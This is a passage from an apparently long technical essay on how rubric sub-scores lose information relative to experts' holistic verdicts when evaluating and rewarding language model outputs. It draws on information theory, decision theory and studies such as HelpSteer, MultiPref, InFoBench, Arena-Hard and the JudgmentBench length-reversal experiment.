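I(V; A, B) = I(V; A) + I(V; B | A) = 0.311 + 0.5 = 0.811.

The figures are worth more to someone who already knows that the memo contains a recommendation.

There is no agreed way to measure how much of the 0.811 bits comes from the interaction. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) subtracts 0.311 bits for A and another 0.311 bits for B, which leaves 0.189 bits. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) applies partial information decomposition to the same case. This method treats the 0.311 bits as information that A and B both provide, so it subtracts 0.311 bits only once and gets 0.5 bits. Riedl and Rosas note that some requirements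 behind the competing definitions contradict one another, so no definition is best for every purpose. Anyone who says that separate scores lose a particular percentage of a judgment because of interactions has to say which definition they are using.

The best linear fit to this verdict is −0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B. It predicts −0.25 for a memo with neither part, 0.25 for a memo with one and 0.75 for a memo with both, where the true values are 0, 0 and 1. It explains two-thirds of the variance (R² = 2/3). The interaction between A and B makes the weighted sum fit imperfectly, but the developer can still get all four verdicts right by calling a memo good whenever the prediction exceeds 0.5. A threshold also works for any number of essential criteria, since the developer can require the maximum total.

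The sum causes more trouble when it is used as a reward, because rewards usually have no threshold. If figures and a recommendation have equal weight, ten memos with only figures have the same average reward as five memos with both and five with neither.

The fit also depends on which responses the developer tests. If memos meet each criterion independently with probability p, the best linear fit has

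R² = 2p / (1 + p).

This is 0.18 when memos rarely meet the criteria (p = 0.1), 0.67 at p = 0.5 and 0.95 at p = 0.9. The expert applies the same standard in all three cases. A weighted sum may therefore look nearly perfect on a strong model's work and much worse on a weak model's. Data are needed to determine how well linear formulas predict experts' judgments in practice.

### Measuring omission loss and aggregation loss

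These quantities allow exact definitions of two of the ways a rubric can lose information. Let V be the expert's holistic verdict, S the full set of sub-scores, and T the total that the aggregation rule produces. The data-processing inequality states that

I(V; T) ≤ I(V; S).

No calculation on the sub-scores can increase what they reveal about the verdict. The proof takes two lines. By the chain rule, the information that S and T together provide about V is

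I(V; S) + I(V; T | S) = I(V; T) + I(V; S | T).

The rule computes T from S, so T adds nothing for someone who already has S, and I(V; T | S) is zero. I(V; S | T) can't be negative, so I(V; S) is at least as large as I(V; T). Rearranging the terms divides the uncertainty of the verdict into three parts:

H(V) = H(V | S) + I(V; S | T) + I(V; T).

H(V | S) is the omission loss, the uncertainty about V that remains after seeing every sub-score. I(V; S | T) is the aggregation loss, the information about V that is in the sub-scores but not in the total. I(V; T) is the information about V that the total preserves.

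If the board needs both a recommendation and figures but the rubric lists only the recommendation, the omission loss is 0.5 bits under any formula. Aggregation loss occurs if the expert cares only about the recommendation but the rubric lists both criteria with equal weights. The verdict then has 1 bit of entropy. Half the memos have a total of 1, and half of those are good, so the total leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty that the sub-scores would have removed. The criteria don't interact in this example, which shows that bad weights alone can cause aggregation loss.

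The inequality assumes that the total depends on the response only through the sub-scores. It doesn't apply when a model judge reads the response along with the rubric and gives one overall score, as in one of the methods that Gunjal and colleagues tried. That score can contain information missing from all the sub-scores. The definition of omission loss also needs care. If graders adjust their sub-scores to fit their verdict, as Sadler describes, H(V | S) gets smaller even though the criteria describe the work no better. If an expert would judge the same memo differently on a different day, that inconsistency also counts as omission loss, though no rubric could or should reproduce it.

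Mutual information also ignores order. In the wine example with equal weights, good meals have totals of 0 or 2 and bad meals have a total of 1. The total identifies every verdict, so the aggregation loss is zero bits, yet anyone who assumes that a higher total means a better meal, as developers nearly always do, will misjudge some meals. If they accept every meal above some cut-off, the accept-or-reject decision preserves at most 0.311 of the 1 bit, because a cut-off can at best separate one of the four meals from the other three. It therefore makes sense to measure aggregation loss after the score has been used, whether in a cut-off, a ranking or a reward.

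Sub-scores have more than enough capacity to record an overall verdict, so lack of capacity doesn't explain what is lost. Zou and Xu calculate that five criteria on a five-point scale can carry at most 5 × log₂ 5, or 11.6 bits, and present this as a limitation compared with their own method. But one overall score on the same scale can carry at most 2.3 bits, and a choice between two memos at most 1. The maximum doesn't show whether the sub-scores concern the right things, and correlated scores like those in EuroExec carry far less than 11.6 bits.

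Zou and Xu also rely on a theorem that counts against their strongest claim. Conditioning reduces entropy, which means extra information can't, on average, raise the remaining uncertainty about something. Recording another sub-score therefore can't destroy information about a verdict the expert has already given.

### When a weighted sum is exactly right

Decision theorists worked out the conditions for additive scores decades ago. In *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), Peter Fishburn complained that most procedures for rating people and products rely on independence, often implicitly, and that nobody had defined it satisfactorily. Fishburn defined it using gambles, and *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) states a version of that definition that draws on Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook. Criteria are additively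 independent if a person is indifferent between any two gambles that match in their probabilities for each criterion taken separately, even if they combine the criteria differently. Utility is a sum of separate functions, one for each criterion, if and only if this condition holds.

The reason is easy to see with two yes-or-no criteria. Compare a gamble that gives both or neither, with equal chances, to a gamble that gives only A or only B, with equal chances. Each gamble offers a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of B. Indifference between them means that

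u(both) + u(neither) = u(only A) + u(only B),

which rearranges to u(both) − u(only B) = u(only A) − u(neither). In other words, A adds the same amount whether or not B is present.

Bacchus and Grove describe a person who assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. If all four outcomes are equally likely, the expected utility is 2. If the person has an even chance of being both healthy and wealthy or being neither, it is 2.5, although the chances of health and of wealth are still 50% each. These gambles have the same proportions as the tables for Model 1 and Model 2.

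That resemblance matters for training because a language model gives different responses to the same prompt. From the developer's point of view, the model is a gamble over responses, and reinforcement learning is designed to raise the average reward. A weighted sum is the right reward only if the developer doesn't care whether good features appear in the same response or in different ones, and for the board's memo the developer clearly does care.

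Ranking finished responses requires less than ranking gambles. Health and wealth with weights of 2 and 1 produce sums of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is the right order, even though these sums give both gambles the same average. An additive ranking requires mutual preferential independence, which means that trade-offs among any group of criteria don't depend on the levels of the others. Suppose an expert prefers a memo with 4 for reasoning and 2 for communication to one with 2 and 4, when both have 5 for fit with the local market. The expert must still prefer it when both have 1 for local fit. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) states that with three or more criteria, an additive value function exists if and only if this condition holds, a result that goes back to Gerard Debreu in 1960. With only two criteria, additivity needs a further condition on the trade-offs.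 The theorem also assumes finely graded criteria. For yes-or-no criteria, preferential independence is still necessary but isn't always sufficient.

A sum of rescaled sub-scores can rank items correctly even when the criteria interact strongly. Suppose a memo's usefulness is its reasoning score multiplied by its communication score. A memo with scores of 5 and 1 has a usefulness of 5, and a memo with scores of 3 and 2 has a usefulness of 6. Adding the raw scores gives 6 for the first memo and 5 for the second, which is the wrong order. Adding the logarithms of the scores always gives the right order, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Here the developer could fix the rubric by rescaling the sub-scores, without adding an interaction term.

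But people who rate one criterion at a time don't produce scores on that scale. Smith and Dyer show this with a person who values a life as its quality, times the square root of its length, times a function of consumption. Asked which quality of life is halfway between 0.2 and 1, the person would naturally answer 0.6. The halfway point in the additive formula is 0.447, so adding scores based on answers like 0.6 can rank lives wrongly. Getting 0.447 from the person would require them to compare exact trade-offs between quality and years, which Smith and Dyer say almost nobody does in practice.

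Scoring each criterion separately and adding the results therefore relies on another condition, difference independence, which means that an improvement on one criterion is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Smith and Dyer found that many published applications don't mention this condition. One example is a 1998 study for the US Air Force that rated 43 systems concepts on 134 attributes and described its methods only as standard techniques. Developers rely on the same condition when they average experts' 1-to-5 ratings of a memo on separate attributes. Smith and Dyer recommend asking the decision-maker directly about trade-offs and about whether an improvement in one attribute is worth more when another is high. Rubric writers could ask their experts the same questions before choosing a formula.

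### Adding interactions to the formula

If the answers show that criteria interact, the developer can add products of sub-scores to the weighted sum. For two criteria the formula becomes

score = w₀ + w_A·A + w_B·B + w_AB·A·B.

For the memo that needs both criteria, the score is A·B. For Bacchus and Grove's person, it is 2 × health + wealth + 2 × health × wealth. Even the wine example has an exact formula, 1 − A − B + 2AB, which gives 1 to the two matching meals and 0 to the others. A formula of this kind that includes every possible product of the criteria can reproduce any table of verdicts on yes-or-no criteria, so in principle the aggregation loss can always be removed.

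A rubric with 11 criteria, about the average in GDP.xlsx, has 55 pairs of criteria, and giving every combination its own weight would take 2,048 weights. Experts can't supply that many, and estimating them would take far more graded responses per task than anyone collects. Formulas between this and a simple sum need fewer weights. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (Fishburn and Keeney, 1975) derives multiplicative and "quasi-additive" formulas from weaker kinds of independence than a simple sum requires. Bacchus and Grove recommend letting criteria interact inside small, possibly overlapping groups and adding up the groups' scores. For example, a rubric could score the recommendation and the figures as one group, then add the points for communication.

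Zou and Xu use such a mixture. For each of seven parts of a story, QUIET multiplies a score for meeting the requirements by 1 plus a score for surprise, and then adds up the seven results. Surprise therefore adds nothing to the score of a passage that fails the requirements. When they replaced the average requirement score within each part with the lowest one, the new ranking of 12 models correlated at 0.88 with the old one, so the choice of rule seems to have mattered only moderately. But the test used one story, the three model judges agreed poorly (0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and a ranking of models can stay stable while scores for individual passages change a lot.

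The Choquet integral is another way to include interactions, and it suits graded scores. The developer assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to every set of criteria instead of to every criterion. The empty set has weight 0, the full set has weight 1, and adding a criterion to a set never lowers its weight. To score a response, put its sub-scores in order from lowest to highest. Multiply the lowest score by the weight of the full set. Then multiply each further increase by the weight of the set of criteria that reach the higher level, and add everything up. With two criteria,

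score = lower + (higher − lower) × weight of the criterion with the higher score.

Suppose reasoning and communication each have a weight of 0.2 alone and a weight of 1 together. A memo rated 0.6 on both criteria gets an overall score of 0.6. A memo rated 0.9 for reasoning and 0.3 for communication also averages 0.6, but its overall score is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.42. If each criterion has a weight of 0.5 alone, the formula gives the plain average. Individual weights of 0 give the lower score and individual weights of 1 give the higher, so the formula covers the range between the conjunctive and disjunctive rules that Sadler suspects graders of mixing.

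A Choquet integral can't represent the wine example, because meeting another criterion never lowers its score, and changing the wine from white to red has to raise the score of a beef dinner and lower the score of a fish dinner. It also needs a weight for every set of criteria, so the number of weights grows as fast as it does with products unless the developer allows interactions only between pairs.

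In *On the interest of interacting criteria in MCDA*, Labreuche distinguishes two purposes that interaction weights can serve. Some weights correct for statistical dependence between criteria, such as the tendency of students who are good at mathematics to be good at physics too. Others express a preference, such as a low tolerance for any weak score. A developer who fits the weights to experts' verdicts should know which purpose they serve, because a correction for correlated criteria may be wrong for a new model whose responses have different correlations.

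Formulas of this general kind are also used outside AI. The defence company Thales has a scoring method that can represent interacting criteria and learn its settings from a decision-maker's simple comparisons. In *BACQ*, Barbaresco, Nowak and colleagues (2024) plan to use a Thales tool to rate quantum computers, and they list earlier applications of the method to trains, cyber security and naval defence.

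None of these formulas can reduce omission loss, because each gives memos with identical sub-scores the same total. If ten memos share one pattern of sub-scores and the expert approves seven, no formula can match the expert's verdict on more than seven, and 0.88 bits of uncertainty remain about each verdict. To reduce the loss, the developer has to add a criterion that separates the three rejected memos from the seven approved ones, or keep the expert's overall verdict alongside the sub-scores. The developer can find out whether the three rejections reflect something missing from the rubric or only the expert's inconsistency by having the expert judge the ten memos again, after enough time to forget them.

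## Data sets with both an overall score and sub-scores

In some data sets, each piece of work has both an overall score and sub-scores. Researchers can fit a formula that predicts the overall score from the sub-scores and report its R², the share of the variation in overall scores that the formula explains. If R² is close to 1, developers lose little by using the formula's score instead of the expert's overall score for work of that kind. If R² is low, the sub-scores may have missed something, but there are other possible causes, such as an expert who would score the same work differently a week later.

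### Ratings of chatbot responses

In *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 contractors scored 37,120 language model responses from 0 to 4 for overall helpfulness and for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A weighted sum of the four attributes explained 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone explained 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so the other three attributes added only 0.3 percentage points.

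This result is less favourable to rubrics than it seems, because correctness was a very broad criterion. It meant including all the pertinent facts and making no errors, so a rater who had scored it had already made most of the holistic judgment.

The correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2, where it reached 0.943, so correctness alone accounted for 89% of the variation in helpfulness. *HelpSteer2* suggests that factual accuracy mattered more once most responses were coherent. Cleaner data may also have contributed. HelpSteer had one rater per response, while HelpSteer2 had at least three, kept the three ratings that agreed best, and discarded about half of all annotations.

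*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) provides some evidence about what the attributes left out. Its annotators explained in writing why they preferred one response, and a language model checked the explanations for 24 factors outside the attributes, such as politeness and empathy. Factors close to the existing attributes appeared in 90.1% of explanations, and purely stylistic ones in 5.9%. This suggests a small omission loss, but only for reasons the annotators could report. Nisbett and Wilson's review suggests they may not have been able to report all of them.

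### When criteria conflict

If one response is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on at least one, every weighted sum with positive weights gives it a higher score, so the choice of weights only matters when the criteria conflict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) analyses 30,425 comparisons from the HUMAINE data set. People compared two responses on task performance, communication style, interaction, and trust and safety, and could also name an overall winner, which they did in 26,843 of the comparisons. We can calculate from the paper's counts how often that choice went against a simple majority of the criteria.

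| How the four criteria split | Comparisons with an overall winner | Overall choice went against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| One response ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none | 22,437 | 196 (0.9%) |
| Three against one | 723 | 28 (3.9%) |
| Two against one, with one tied | 2,002 | 263 (13.1%) |
| Equal numbers on each side, or all tied | 1,681 | No majority |

Counting criteria with equal weights gave the same winner as the person's overall choice in 92% of these comparisons, the opposite winner in 2% and a tie in 6%. Agreement was high mostly because the criteria didn't conflict in 84% of the comparisons. When the criteria conflicted but a majority favored one option, the count disagreed with the overall choice 11% of the time.

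Better weights might fix some of these errors. In the three-against-one cases, people rejected the majority 14 times out of 225 when safety was the outvoted criterion and 14 times out of 498 when another criterion was. They may give safety extra weight in general, or only when a response is dangerous, which would be an interaction. These numbers are too small to tell which.

Pan and colleagues also looked for weights that fit individual raters in MultiPref, another set of comparisons. For each rater, they took up to four early comparisons in which the criteria conflicted and searched for positive weights that reproduced the rater's choices. No such weights existed for 2 of the 80 raters. This was an easy test to pass because raters averaged only about two such comparisons each. In later conflicts where the fitted weights implied a choice, that choice differed from the rater's overall choice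 in 16 of 106 cases (15%).

### Sub-scores from the same person and from others

In all these data sets, the person who gave the overall score also gave the sub-scores, usually in one sitting. The form for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, collects ratings of correctness and coherence together with an overall rating. A close match between the two kinds of score could mean that the sub-scores capture the judgment, or that raters fitted the sub-scores to their verdict, as Sadler's graders did.

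Pan and colleagues used the MultiPref data set to test what happens when the overall choice and the sub-scores come from different raters. MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of responses (*ResponseRank*, 2025). Two crowdworkers and two domain experts independently judged each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference (*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2025). Pan and colleagues kept each rater's overall choice but replaced that rater's sub-scores with the average of the other three raters'. They then looked at 2,707 comparisons in which both sets of sub-scores pointed to a winner without any conflict.

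The rater's own sub-scores contradicted the overall choice in 16 cases, or 0.6%. The other raters' sub-scores contradicted it in 780, or 28.8%. In a further test on 2,175 comparisons, using sub-scores from just one other rater raised the error rate by about 29 percentage points, so averaging across raters did not cause the gap.

The halo effect probably explains only part of this difference. MultiPref's raters often disagree about which response is better overall. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports their agreement as a weighted Cohen's kappa of only 0.268. If two people prefer different responses because one found an error the other missed, their sub-scores will differ too, even without a halo effect. To isolate the halo effect, researchers could have raters give an overall verdict and then score the criteria weeks later, when they no longer remember the verdict.

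The gap matters for training whatever its cause, because the sub-scores used in training come from a model judge rather than from the experts. A formula that reproduces experts' verdicts from their own sub-scores could do much worse with the judge's sub-scores.

*Explaining Holistic Essay Scores in Comparative Judgment Assessments* (De Vrindt, Bouwer and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this problem. Several assessors compared Dutch essays in pairs to produce the overall scores, and software predicted the sub-scores from linguistic features of the text, so one rater's impression could not directly produce both. The predicted sub-scores still helped to explain the overall scores, though with some biases.

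### Grant reviews by scientists

Reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) are experts judging difficult work, so their scores may be more relevant to professional rubrics than ratings of chatbots are. *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* explains that they consider a research proposal's significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. Each reviewer also gives an overall impact score, and the final score is the average across the panel.

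The *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)* covers a grant for early-career scientists, which is judged on slightly different criteria. The research plan correlated most strongly with the final overall score, at 0.78, which corresponds to 61% of the variation. The research environment correlated least, at 0.49. Most applicants scored well on environment, and a criterion that hardly varies can't explain much variation in the overall score, so the low correlation doesn't mean that reviewers cared little about it.

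The criteria also correlated with one another, most strongly for mentor and environment (0.63). The evaluation suggests that strong mentors tend to work at strong institutions. If so, the correlation reflects real differences among applicants, and a halo effect isn't needed to explain it.

The study *NIH peer review* used sub-scores to investigate why Black applicants received worse overall scores than white applicants. It found that preliminary criterion scores fully accounted for the gap, so the overall scores added no further disparity. A rubric total would have shown the same disparity as the overall scores. But the study can't establish that the disparity began with the criteria, because reviewers may have adjusted those scores to match an overall impression.

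### Experts who checked the requirements one by one

Huynh and colleagues analysed InFoBench, a test of how well language models follow instructions. It comes closer than the other data sets to a fair comparison of overall scores and sub-scores. Three experts rated five models' responses to each of 50 instructions, giving each response an overall score from 1 to 5. They also answered yes-or-no questions about the requirements in each instruction, such as whether a response contained exactly two tables, so the overall scores and the checks concerned the same requirements.

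The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how two sets of scores order every pair of responses. A τ of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The τ between the experts' overall scores and the share of requirements they marked as met was about 0.53. (The paper gives this value as 0.534 in one place and 0.551 in another.) Without ties, a τ of 0.53 would mean that the two methods put about 77% of pairs in the same order.

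Some of the disagreement may come from counting each requirement equally in the share of requirements met. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the experts weighted them unequally in their overall scores. Ties also matter, because all responses that meet every requirement score 100%, although an expert may think some of them much better than others. The overall scores were also noisy. The three experts all gave the same overall score to only 25.9% of responses, and gave three different scores to 20.9%.

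Huynh and colleagues also compared overall scores and sub-scores for school essays on three topics, where τ was 0.591, 0.656 and 0.681. It's harder to draw conclusions from these figures because the two kinds of score came from different people using different rubrics. Raters using one overall rubric were told to ignore spelling and grammar, which the corresponding sub-scores included. The researchers also used a stricter rule for essays, ranking one above another only if it was at least equal on every sub-score and higher on at least one.

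Two model judges from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, then scored the same work for the study. The table shows how well three methods reproduced the InFoBench experts' overall scores.

| What the model judge did | τ for GPT-4o | τ for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Gave one overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Checked each requirement in a separate request | 0.474 | 0.421 |
| Checked all the requirements in one request | 0.34 | 0.183 |

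GPT-4o's overall score matched the experts' overall scores about as well as the experts' own checks did. Adding three worked examples raised τ to 0.585 for GPT-4o and 0.578 for Llama, but neither increase was statistically significant. For the essays, with the original rubrics and separate requests, overall scoring came closer to the human overall scores than sub-scores did in five of six comparisons. The exception was Llama on one topic, where sub-scores reached 0.710 and the overall score reached 0.700.

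When the judges checked all the requirements in one request, they answered "yes" too often. This lowered their agreement with the experts' own checks to 0.167 for GPT-4o and 0.166 for Llama, compared with 0.464 and 0.445 for separate requests. Huynh and colleagues attribute the difference to confirmation bias, in which an early opinion influences later answers. This is much like a halo effect, and the researchers could measure it by changing only how the judge received the questions.

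Requesting each score separately usually improved agreement with human scores on essays too, but by less and not always. GPT-4o's agreement on organization rose from 0.448 to 0.497 on one topic, but its agreement on content fell from 0.652 to 0.610 on another. Content was the first criterion in the combined request, so no earlier score could have influenced it.

The judges' overall scores and sub-scores matched each other closely on the essays. When the two were requested separately, τ was between 0.685 and 0.854, higher than for the human scores on every topic. Huynh and colleagues note that the same model gave both kinds of score, while different people gave the human overall scores and sub-scores. This consistency doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since a judge that gave an essay the same mark on every criterion because of its polished style would also be consistent.

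### Schematic adherence in model judges

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how well a formula could predict a judge's overall verdict from the same judge's sub-scores. They called the R² of this prediction "schematic adherence". They studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions. Four model judges compared pairs of responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Each verdict used a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

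The researchers first fitted a weighted sum of the five sub-scores. They then added the square of each sub-score and, to allow for interactions, the product of every pair.

| Judge | R², weighted sum | R², with squares and interactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 |
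| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 |

The fuller formula explained between 0.10 and 0.74 of the variation, only 0.02 to 0.04 more than the weighted sum. This is evidence that interactions do not account for most of the mismatch, at least in these judges. But the researchers fitted one formula to all 500 questions, so they could not find interactions that vary from question to question. For example, figures in a memo to a board may be worthless without a recommendation, while an answer to a history question needs neither.

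The judges' instructions create a similar problem, because they told each judge to consider how much each criterion should count for each question. A judge might consider only correctness on half of the questions and only style on the other half. If the two sub-scores are uncorrelated and vary equally, a single weighted sum of the sub-scores explains only half of the variation in the judge's verdicts, even though the judge follows its rubric perfectly.

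However, the rank correlation between the judges' sub-scores was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, which Feuer and colleagues take as a sign that the judges could not tell the criteria apart. If the sub-scores are that similar in individual judgments, and not only in each model's average, changing the weights would hardly affect the verdict, and the low R² would need another explanation. Unreadable replies could explain it, because the researchers recorded a missing verdict as "no preference". In the settings without reasoning, about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's sub-scores were missing, compared with 0.06% for GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest R².

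Feuer and colleagues also repeated the analysis after converting the verdicts into a rating for each model, as the benchmark does for its leaderboard, and R² jumped to 0.998. They argue that the conversion hides the judges' inconsistency. It also averages over hundreds of questions, which cancels out random errors. With a dozen models at most, even a formula with no real basis can fit well. The fuller formula has 20 terms besides the constant, enough to fit any ranking of twelve models exactly.

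### Correcting for repeatability

A low R² can therefore occur because the rubric omits something the expert considered, because the formula lacks interactions between sub-scores, or because the scores are noisy. In the wine example, a weighted sum of the two sub-scores explains none of the variation in the verdict, even though the sub-scores fully determine it. Careless scoring by the expert can produce the same R² even with a perfect rubric.

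Noise in the sub-scores also lowers R². Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, had three readers score 30 Korean essays on 16 criteria. The average of the readers' total scores had a reliability of 0.821, where 1 is perfect, but the average of their scores for natural phrasing had a reliability of only 0.231. Even if natural phrasing strongly affected a reader's opinion of an essay, scores this unreliable would show only a weak relationship between the two.

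Researchers can correct for noise in the overall score by having the expert give it twice, far enough apart to forget the first score. Treat each score as a stable opinion plus a random error that is different each time. If the errors are unrelated and equally large in both rounds, the correlation between the rounds equals the stable opinion's share of the variation:

repeatability = variance of the stable opinion / variance of the overall score.

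Sub-scores can't predict random error, so R² can exceed the repeatability only by chance. Dividing R² by the repeatability gives the share of the expert's stable opinion that the formula explains.

In an invented example, an expert gives overall scores and sub-scores to 200 memos on the grocery question. A weighted sum of the sub-scores explains 48% of the variation in the overall scores, and adding interactions between sub-scores raises this to 56%. A month later the expert gives the memos new overall scores, which have a correlation of 0.80 with the old ones.

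| Source of variation in the overall scores | Share of all variation | Share of the stable opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by the weighted sum | 48% | 60% |
| Added by interactions | 8% | 10% |
| Stable but unexplained | 24% | 30% |
| Random error | 20% | – |

The sub-scores seem to miss 44% of the judgment before the correction, but after it they miss 30% of the part that the expert would repeat. If the correlation between rounds had been 0.56, the same sub-scores would have missed nothing. The 30% probably overstates omission loss, because it includes any more complicated interactions and the noise in the sub-scores. Scoring the criteria twice and averaging the results would reduce that noise.

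The correction fails if the same random error affects both the sub-scores and the overall score. An expert in a bad mood may mark down a memo's reasoning, communication and overall quality together, so the sub-scores predict part of the error in the overall score. The researchers can avoid this by using the first month's sub-scores to predict the second month's overall scores.

Agreement between raters can't be used in place of repeatability, because part of their disagreement is a lasting difference in taste, which a rater's own sub-scores can reflect. Before quality control, HelpSteer2's raters agreed on helpfulness with a weighted kappa of only 0.465. If that were the ceiling for R² in such data, HelpSteer's R² of 73% would be impossible.

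Repeated scoring is easy with model judges. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) ran their judges five times on the same material to measure how much the scores varied. They treat the variation that the sub-scores leave unexplained as bias, which makes sense when the instructions forbid other criteria, as those for Arena-Hard Auto did. But it would be wrong to call it bias when an expert marks down a memo for a fatal flaw that the rubric omits. Repeated scoring by humans costs more, but it needn't take many ratings. For InFoBench, a second overall score from each of the three experts on all 250 responses would take 750.

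## Experiments in which experts used rubrics and direct comparisons

A formula can predict an expert's overall scores almost perfectly even if the expert is wrong about the work. To find out whether rubrics or holistic judgments are more accurate, researchers need work whose quality they know independently of the experts. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues had a model write legal documents at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers then scored some of the documents with rubrics and compared others in pairs.

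### The JudgmentBench experiment

The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private test set owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. Sixteen concerned business transactions and fourteen litigation. One task was to write counterarguments to a summary judgment brief, and another was to write a checklist for closing a stock purchase. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts had reviewed it. Under the rubrics, responses gained points for good features and lost points for faults such as invented or irrelevant material.

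Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents. Its instructions listed six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. For each document, the researchers set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". They generated 50 versions per level for each task, so that the results wouldn't depend on one unusually good or bad document.

The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven worked at large US firms, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. For each task, a lawyer received one document at each level. The lawyer either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better document in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. Lawyers alternated methods from task to task, so none used both on the same task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise comparisons.

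| Measure | Pairwise comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-quality document | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The win rate is the share of pairs in which one lawyer ranked the higher-quality document first. Tied rubric scores count as half a win, and guessing would give 50%.

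The rank correlations make the difference look much larger than the win rates do, for two reasons. First, a rank correlation over three levels is coarse. Without ties it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two neighbouring levels in a perfect ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.5. Second, Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers' judgments on a task, about 17 for each pair of levels, before calculating the correlation. If 17 lawyers independently pick the better document 66.9% of the time each, the majority picks it about 93% of the time, but if they each pick it 54.2% of the time, the majority picks it only about 64% of the time. The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model and average scores instead of a vote, but these ways of pooling have a similar effect.

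The win rates therefore better show how much one lawyer's judgment improves. They differ by 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6). The rank correlation is more relevant to a benchmark that can have many lawyers score each task. Even then, adding lawyers can't correct a fault in the rubric, because their average score gets closer to whatever the rubric rewards.

The time saved by direct comparison also depends on the number of documents. Three documents make three pairs, so the lawyers made the same number of judgments with each method. Six documents make fifteen pairs. At the median times, comparing all fifteen would take 29 minutes, and scoring the six documents with a rubric would take 28. A Bradley–Terry model doesn't need every pair, but it needs several comparisons for each document.

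The intended order is also an uncertain standard. A transactional lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed several ways of producing quality differences and judged this one realistic. But when GPT-5.4 compared documents from neighbouring levels, it picked the higher level only 69 times out of 100 for excellent against good and 67 for good against intermediate. Other methods had produced up to 90% agreement, but the researchers chose a harder test so that the comparisons wouldn't be trivial. Some "good" documents may have been better than the "excellent" ones they were compared with, so a perfect judge might score well below 100%.

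### Reversing the lengths

In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the higher-level document was also the longer one, so always choosing the longer document would have identified the higher-level one more often than any lawyer in the study did. The median excellent document was about twice as long as the intermediate one for the same task.

The lawyers were clearly doing more than counting words, since the longer document won only 66.9% of the time. Its win rate was also similar whether the difference in length was small or large, at 64.0% in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. But the lawyers could still have favoured the longer document whenever they were unsure. The median comparison took under two minutes, which is fast for the amount of text. Half of the pairs differed by about 600 words or more, which suggests that a typical pair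 had at least 1,800 words in total. Each document appeared in two comparisons, so the lawyers were faster partly because they had already read some of the documents.

To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again after reversing which document was longer. They kept the excellent document and had the model write a new, longer document at the lower level. For example, if the excellent document had 1,000 words and the original intermediate one had 500, the target for the new one was 1,500. The excellent documents had won 70.3% of these pairs in the original study, when they were longer, but won 43.7% when they were shorter.

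The researchers used a simple model to estimate how much of the original advantage came from length. Let L be the part of the excellent document's advantage that goes with being longer, and Q the part that comes from everything else. Then

win rate before = 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

win rate after = 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 0.133, and adding them gives Q = 0.070. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. If length favoured neither document, the excellent one would win 57.0% of the time. The confidence interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so this win rate could be from about 51% to 63%.

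The model assumes that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. It also assumes that Q stays the same, which is doubtful because the lower-quality document is a new text, and a language model that has to write three times as many words may add useful analysis. Suppose the true values were Q = 0.12 and L = 0.083, and the longer version reduced Q to 0.02. The win rates would again be 70.3% and 43.7%, but the length-balanced rate for the original documents would be 62%. If the extra words were instead padding that made the document worse, the model would underestimate the effect of length.

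A large length effect wouldn't necessarily be a bias, because a longer legal analysis may cover exceptions that a client needs to know about. The experiment can't distinguish a lawyer who values the extra content from one who is impressed by the number of pages.

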